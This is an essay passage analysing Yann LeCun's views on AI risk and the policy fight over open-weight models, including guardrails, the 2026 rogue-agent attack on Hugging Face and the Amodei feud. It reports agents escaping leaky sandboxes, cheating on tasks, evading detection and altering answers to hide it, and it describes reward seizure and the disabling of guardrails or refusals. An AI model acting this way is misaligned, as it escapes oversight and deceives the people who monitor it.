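He also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He said evolution built that desire into social species such as humans, baboons and wolves, but not into orangutans, which are almost as smart as we are. Safety researchers mostly agree that intelligence alone doesn't bring this desire, but they think an AI could seek control as a means to something else. Geoffrey Hinton made this argument in September 2026, saying that AI systems may derive subgoals that lead them to want to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In *Reasoning Through Arguments Against Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio gave the example of a system trained to maximise a reward, which might do best by seizing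 control of the reward and then preventing people from taking it back. The orangutan is a poor example for LeCun, because humans have driven it close to extinction by clearing its forests, without any wish to dominate it.

LeCun would answer that engineers can rule out such means with guardrails. At 2:12 he conceded that today's LLMs "are not controllable", but he said objective-driven AI would be. Such a system has a world model, f, which predicts the state of the world that would follow from an action. Starting from the present state s, the system compares possible actions and picks the action a that makes this total as small as possible:

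C(f(s, a)) + λ₁G₁(f(s, a)) + … + λₖGₖ(f(s, a))

C measures how far the predicted outcome falls short of the task. Each G is a guardrail that adds a penalty if the outcome breaks a rule, and each λ sets that rule's weight. LeCun's examples were a rule to obey humans and another not to obey them if that would hurt other people. An LLM doesn't score outcomes this way before answering, so fine-tuning can make bad answers less likely but can't make the model check an answer against a rule first.

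The guardrails apply to the predicted outcome, so they miss any harm the world model fails to predict. Someone also has to define "hurting people" precisely enough for a computer to score it in situations nobody has thought of, or the system may choose a harmful action that scores well. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2023), a reply to LeCun's 2022 paper on the design. LeCun plans to hardwire the system's basic drives, but Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write drives that would make a powerful AI reliably kind or obedient. In an open system, anyone could also switch off a guardrail by setting its λ in the formula to zero.

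The design didn't exist in 2024, and LeCun's company was still developing it in October 2026. In the meantime, he wanted Meta to release LLMs, which by his own account nobody can control. He can hold both views only if LLMs are too limited to do great harm. At the Seoul event, he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. 金融界 reports that he also said there that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain their behaviour completely, so he seems to think it helps but isn't fully reliable. Fine-tuning is also the safeguard that users of an open model can most easily undo.

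Last, LeCun argued that safety comes from repeated improvement. He admitted that guardrails will sometimes be wrong and that nobody will have a mathematical proof of safety, but he called it "ridiculous" to think that one small mistake would kill everyone. Turbojets became extraordinarily reliable through decades of refinement, he said, without a general theory of safety or a separate safety group at the manufacturers. He left out the aviation authorities, which don't let a new type of engine carry passengers until its maker has shown, for example, that the casing will contain a broken blade. They can also ground engines that turn out to have a fault, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

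Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity, responded to LeCun's views in June 2024 on episode 431 of Fridman's podcast. He agreed that open source had been good for ordinary software, because many people test it and find its errors, but thought this would stop being true as developers moved from tools to agents. Someone whose account is hacked can get a new password, he said, but humanity would get no second chance after an existential disaster. The point about existential disasters is true by definition, but it doesn't show that early mistakes will be disasters. Yampolskiy and LeCun's disagreement is about whether small failures will come first and teach engineers enough to prevent a disaster.

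### LLMs since the podcast

Early in the episode LeCun said that LLMs "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan". One of his arguments was mathematical. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones, and that these errors are independent. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still reasonable is then:

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer would be free of errors 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. This assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption". It turned out to be a bad one, because models can notice a mistake and correct it later in the answer, and developers now train them to work through long chains of steps. By late 2026, AI models had settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. GLM-5.3's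 attacks on Firefox also involved planning in any ordinary sense of the word.

LeCun has conceded that AI can prove theorems, as he said in Seoul (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). 박 reports that he said current AI merely reproduces human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. He explains the exception by saying that LLMs do well where sequences are predictable, and that most of the real world is not (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He still regards LLMs as a dead end, as he said in Paris in July (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), and still points out that no robot can do what an untrained ten-year-old can.

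On the podcast he supported this view by saying that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much as an LLM's training text. The LessWrong post cites an estimate of the optic nerve's capacity ten times lower than his, which would cut the ratio to about five, and adds that the useful information is probably far less than the raw data. LeCun may still be right that human-level intelligence needs more than text. But software is a very large exception for safety, because banks, hospitals and power grids run on it, and an AI can do a great deal of damage there even if it can't do physical tasks like loading a dishwasher.

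### The rogue agents of 2026

LeCun's opinion of the dangers has hardly changed. In a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in June 2026, he warned that a few proprietary systems from China and the American West Coast would be very dangerous for democracy and human rights (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*). That month he also compared blocking an AI because it seems dangerous with medieval obscurantism (Alcolea, 2026, *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*). After the attack on Hugging Face, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, but the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

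Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, takes a similar view. He calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and thinks the fear of it does harm (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). But Bengio described the same summer's events very differently in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He said that agents had acted against instructions, broken out of containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection and altered their answers to hide the cheating. If he is right about the concealment, engineers can't count on seeing the faults that LeCun expects them to correct.

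LeCun's and Bengio's accounts differ less than they seem to. The agents pursued their task by means that nobody had authorised, and LeCun stresses the task while Bengio stresses the means. But if LeCun is right that the agents were only carrying out their task, then they attacked another company without anyone having built in a desire to dominate. Hinton describes this mechanism, which LeCun left out when he talked about orangutans.

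LeCun is more convincing when he says that better engineering would have prevented these attacks. Bengio agrees that cybersecurity and human monitoring are necessary, but he thinks that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves the problem of unintended goals, some AI will almost certainly get through the defences (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). Nothing that happened in 2026 settles this disagreement. The incidents are still relevant to open models, because the leaky sandboxes belonged to OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies in the world, and people who download an open agent will run it in whatever sandbox they can build, if they use one at all.

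## The argument in the policy debate over open-weight models

LeCun wanted governments to leave open models alone, and in 2024 the United States mostly did, but it is harder to show that the podcast contributed. A law, official report or speech that cited the episode would be good evidence. A decision-maker repeating LeCun's reasoning soon afterward, in a form nobody else had used, would also be some evidence. Later uses of the same argument prove very little, because LeCun and many others had been making it since 2023. The Decoder reported a similar warning from him when Llama 2 was still Meta's newest model.

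Little direct evidence links the episode to the policy debate. The clearest written response to it, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, is a forum post, not a policy document. Neither Zuckerberg's open letter of July 2024 nor the industry's letter of July 2026 mentions LeCun or the podcast.

The interview could not have influenced the European Union's AI Act's exemption for open models, because negotiators settled the Act in December 2023, three months before LeCun spoke to Fridman. The exemption spares developers some paperwork if they publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free licence. They must still respect copyright and summarise their training data, and the exemption does not cover models powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk".

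### The decisions of 2024

The NTIA had already opened its consultation on open weights when the episode came out, and it published its conclusions on 30 July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. Like LeCun, the agency said that open weights reduce a few large developers' control of the market, and it judged the dangers by marginal risk, as he had done when he compared an LLM with a search engine. It more likely took that approach from the researchers who had written about marginal risk that February than from him. Its conclusion was more cautious than his, because it thought the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

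Zuckerberg's letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, came out a week earlier, together with the weights of Llama 3.1. His view of misuse was close to LeCun's. He wrote that the starting point should be whether a model can do more harm than information people can quickly find through Google, and he expected institutions with more computing power to check bad actors with less. He also warned against leaving power with a few companies. He hardly mentioned culture or language, though, and wrote more about business, including his frustration at having to build Meta's services on Apple's platforms. LeCun had been pressing for open release inside Meta since before Llama 2, so the resemblance is better evidence of his influence as an employee than of the podcast's influence.

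LeCun campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and the state could have sued them if they failed. LeCun argued on social media that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He said developers would stop releasing their models if they were liable for what other people did with them. He also thought the bill's supporters feared a takeover that was not going to happen. Hinton and Bengio backed the bill. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

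Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, the outcome LeCun wanted. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. This overlaps with LeCun's point about regulating uses. But Newsom did not share LeCun's view of the danger, and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

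LeCun made the cultural argument to governments most fully at the UN Security Council in December 2024. He repeated his case for many different assistants and added that countries should train an open model together. The Council adopted no resolution. In a June 2026 speech, LeCun said his message "didn't go very far", according to the United Nations transcript. He said he had also tried and failed to persuade Meta's leaders to take a large part in the plan. The plan became Project Tapestry after he left Meta.

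### Kimi K3 and the open letter

The argument over open weights intensified again in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Trump administration was considering responses, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Around 20 July, reports appeared that officials had revived a plan to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

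Four days later a group of companies published an open letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Press reports give different numbers of signatories because the list kept growing. Nvidia's original version, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and PPC Land's article on Amodei's reply put the total at 77. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 a day later. Neither LeCun's company nor the AI Alliance is on that list.

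The signatories share LeCun's dislike of concentration, but for different reasons. They say open weights let a start-up or a hospital use advanced AI without paying top prices, keep customers from being locked into one supplier, and drive down costs through competition. On security, they argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The letter does not discuss languages, the press or democracy. It has a patriotic purpose, which brings it closer to LeCun's 2023 Senate testimony than to the podcast.

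The letter concedes more than LeCun usually does. It calls the risks of open weights "real and distinct" and admits that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified copies. It avoids naming China, although Chinese models had prompted the dispute. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the American companies were in an awkward position because China's president, Xi Jinping, was making much the same case for openness and against restrictions.

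### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business, which depends on selling access to closed models. Amodei replied on 27 July, in a post published by Anthropic, that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American companies from using open models would shield Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

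Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He argues that openness makes no difference to this danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. He therefore wants tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against industrial-scale distillation. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that pursue their own goals. To address these risks, he proposes compulsory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

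He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses, but he rejected the claim that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while organising a defence might take years.

The same tests could still affect open and closed models very differently. A closed model that can explain how to make a pathogen may pass, because its owner can filter requests and block suspicious users. An open model with the same capability would have to remain safe after users had trained away its refusals. Above some level of capability, the same test could pass most closed models and block every open one, even if no law mentioned open weights. Amodei's opposition to a ban does not answer this objection. He says that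 testing should determine whether open models pose a greater risk, and that developers may find ways to make them safer, such as the modular training methods Anthropic has studied with AE Studio. If those methods fail, the tests would block models that are dangerous. Whether that is a fault in the proposal depends on how great the danger from misuse is, a factual question on which LeCun and Amodei disagree.

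The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that limiting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. Enforcement would also be difficult. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global and include China. If China refused, the United States could test only its own developers, but Americans who wanted open models would then depend even more on Chinese ones. Or the United States could bar American companies from using untested Chinese weights, which is close to the ban that Amodei considers useless.

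The day after his post, Amodei and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Willison lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them, although OpenAI had just signed the letter defending open weights.

### Where American policy stands

The United States has no general ban on open-weight models. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan recommended encouraging open models, partly because they could become standards abroad and spread American values. The interest in curbing Chinese models a year later was a change of direction, but developers could still use them in late November 2026, when DeepSeek's models still topped the usage rankings on OpenRouter. Amodei says the administration has moved towards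 testing models before release. Congress had not required such tests by early December.

So far the government has acted more forcefully against closed models. In the summer of 2026, it imposed export controls after Anthropic disputed the seriousness of a security flaw that the White House had pointed out. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the controls took two of the company's models, Fable and Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that other countries should not rely on American companies, since a decision in Washington cut off foreign customers. It also shows a power that governments give up with open weights, because they could not have withdrawn those however serious the flaw was.

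LeCun objected to the controls even though they affected a company he had been attacking. At the VivaTech fair in Paris that June, he compared the controls to a ban on the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He has made this comparison for years, at greatest length in his conversation with Fridman.

### The printing press and the Ottoman ban

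From 2:40 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun argued that AI assistants will make people smarter, as printing did. Cheap books gave more people a reason to learn to read. He said this led to the Enlightenment, science and democracy, and that without it there would have been no American or French Revolution. He admitted that printing also had terrible consequences, because people who could read the Bible found that they disagreed with their priests, and Europe went through 200 years of religious conflict. But he said nobody today would call the invention harmful overall.

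LeCun contrasted Europe with the Ottoman Empire, which he said banned printing in Arabic for 200 years while allowing it in Latin and Hebrew. He had assumed the rulers wanted to protect religious dogma and their control of the population. Then Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI in the United Arab Emirates, told him they also wanted to protect the powerful guild of calligraphers. LeCun asked who would benefit from a ban on AI today, and went on to talk about jobs. He did not apply the story to open weights.

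Historians disagree about how much printing achieved by itself. Elizabeth Eisenstein, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), argued that it was central to the Reformation and the rise of modern science, which is broadly LeCun's view. Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were often pirated and full of errors, and that readers learned to trust them only after printers, booksellers and scholars had worked out ways to vouch for them. If Johns is right, spreading AI widely will not make people better informed unless someone finds ways to vouch for its answers.

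The evidence for the Ottoman ban is weaker. One sultan supposedly forbade printing in 1485 and another renewed the order in 1515, but in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Kathryn Schwartz traced this story to European writers and found no firm Ottoman evidence for such orders. There was still a long delay. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the 1490s, but Ibrahim Müteferrika did not open his press for Turkish books in Arabic script until the 1720s, with the sultan's permission. His books sold slowly, so low demand may have mattered as well as official resistance. The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin have argued that rulers held printing back because it threatened the religious authorities who gave them legitimacy. Their argument is closer to LeCun's first explanation than to the one about calligraphers.

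The Catholic Church's response to the printing press is a closer parallel to the present dispute. The Church was an early customer, contrary to LeCun's claim that it disliked the press but had no choice. Gutenberg's press printed indulgences in the 1450s. In 1515 Pope Leo X ordered printers to obtain approval before publishing anything. Amodei's tests resemble this requirement more than a ban, and the history of censorship gives LeCun good reason to ask who would grant approval. But censors judged ideas, while the tests would look for abilities such as breaking into computers, which an AI agent can do by itself and a book cannot.

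### LeCun's accusation against Amodei

In a UN speech that Richardson's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* dates to 23 June 2026, LeCun said that limiting access to AI for security reasons was like limiting the printing press in the 15th century on the grounds that nobody could control what people would print. He called the dangers from cyberattacks and biological weapons "very, very widely overstated" but offered no new evidence about either.

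On 22 November, LeCun directed the charge at Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Replying to a video of Amodei testifying to the US Senate, he said Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reports that LeCun compared Amodei's conduct to the Ottomans banning the printing press to keep control of dogma. He no longer mentioned the calligraphers. He also said that Amodei had left OpenAI because Amodei would not have been in control there.

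观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) dates the hearing to 25 July 2023, so the video was more than three years old. Amodei told the senators that a company that runs its own model can monitor its use, cut off a user or change the model's behavior. After an uncontrolled release, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands." He called that path very dangerous and recommended testing and auditing powerful new models. He had not replied to LeCun's post when Faisal wrote on 25 November, but he had already answered most of it in his testimony and his July 2026 post, where he asked for tests and not for a law against open models. LeCun could still say that the tests would have the same effect as such a law, but that prediction would not be evidence of what Amodei intends.

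The reference to GPT-2 has more substance. In February 2019, when Amodei was a senior research manager at OpenAI, the company withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce false news. Researchers at Cornell University later asked people to rate the credibility of its texts. 观察者网 reported scores of 6.91 out of ten for the full model and 6.72 for a version half its size that was already public. The fear was exaggerated, at least for that model. But OpenAI published the full weights that November, so it had delayed the release by nine months, not tried to outlaw anything. GPT-2 could also barely keep to a subject for a page, so a false alarm about it is weak evidence about models that can break into computer networks.

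LeCun has questioned his opponents' motives since at least October 2023, when he accused Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying", as Futurism reported. Anthropic does gain if customers distrust free alternatives, but LeCun was then working for Meta, which gained from having its free models left unregulated. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest has taken over the debate on all sides. The signatories of the July letter are a fair example, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and many of the others save money by using open ones. A commercial motive is a reason to check a company's claims about danger, but it doesn't show that they are false.
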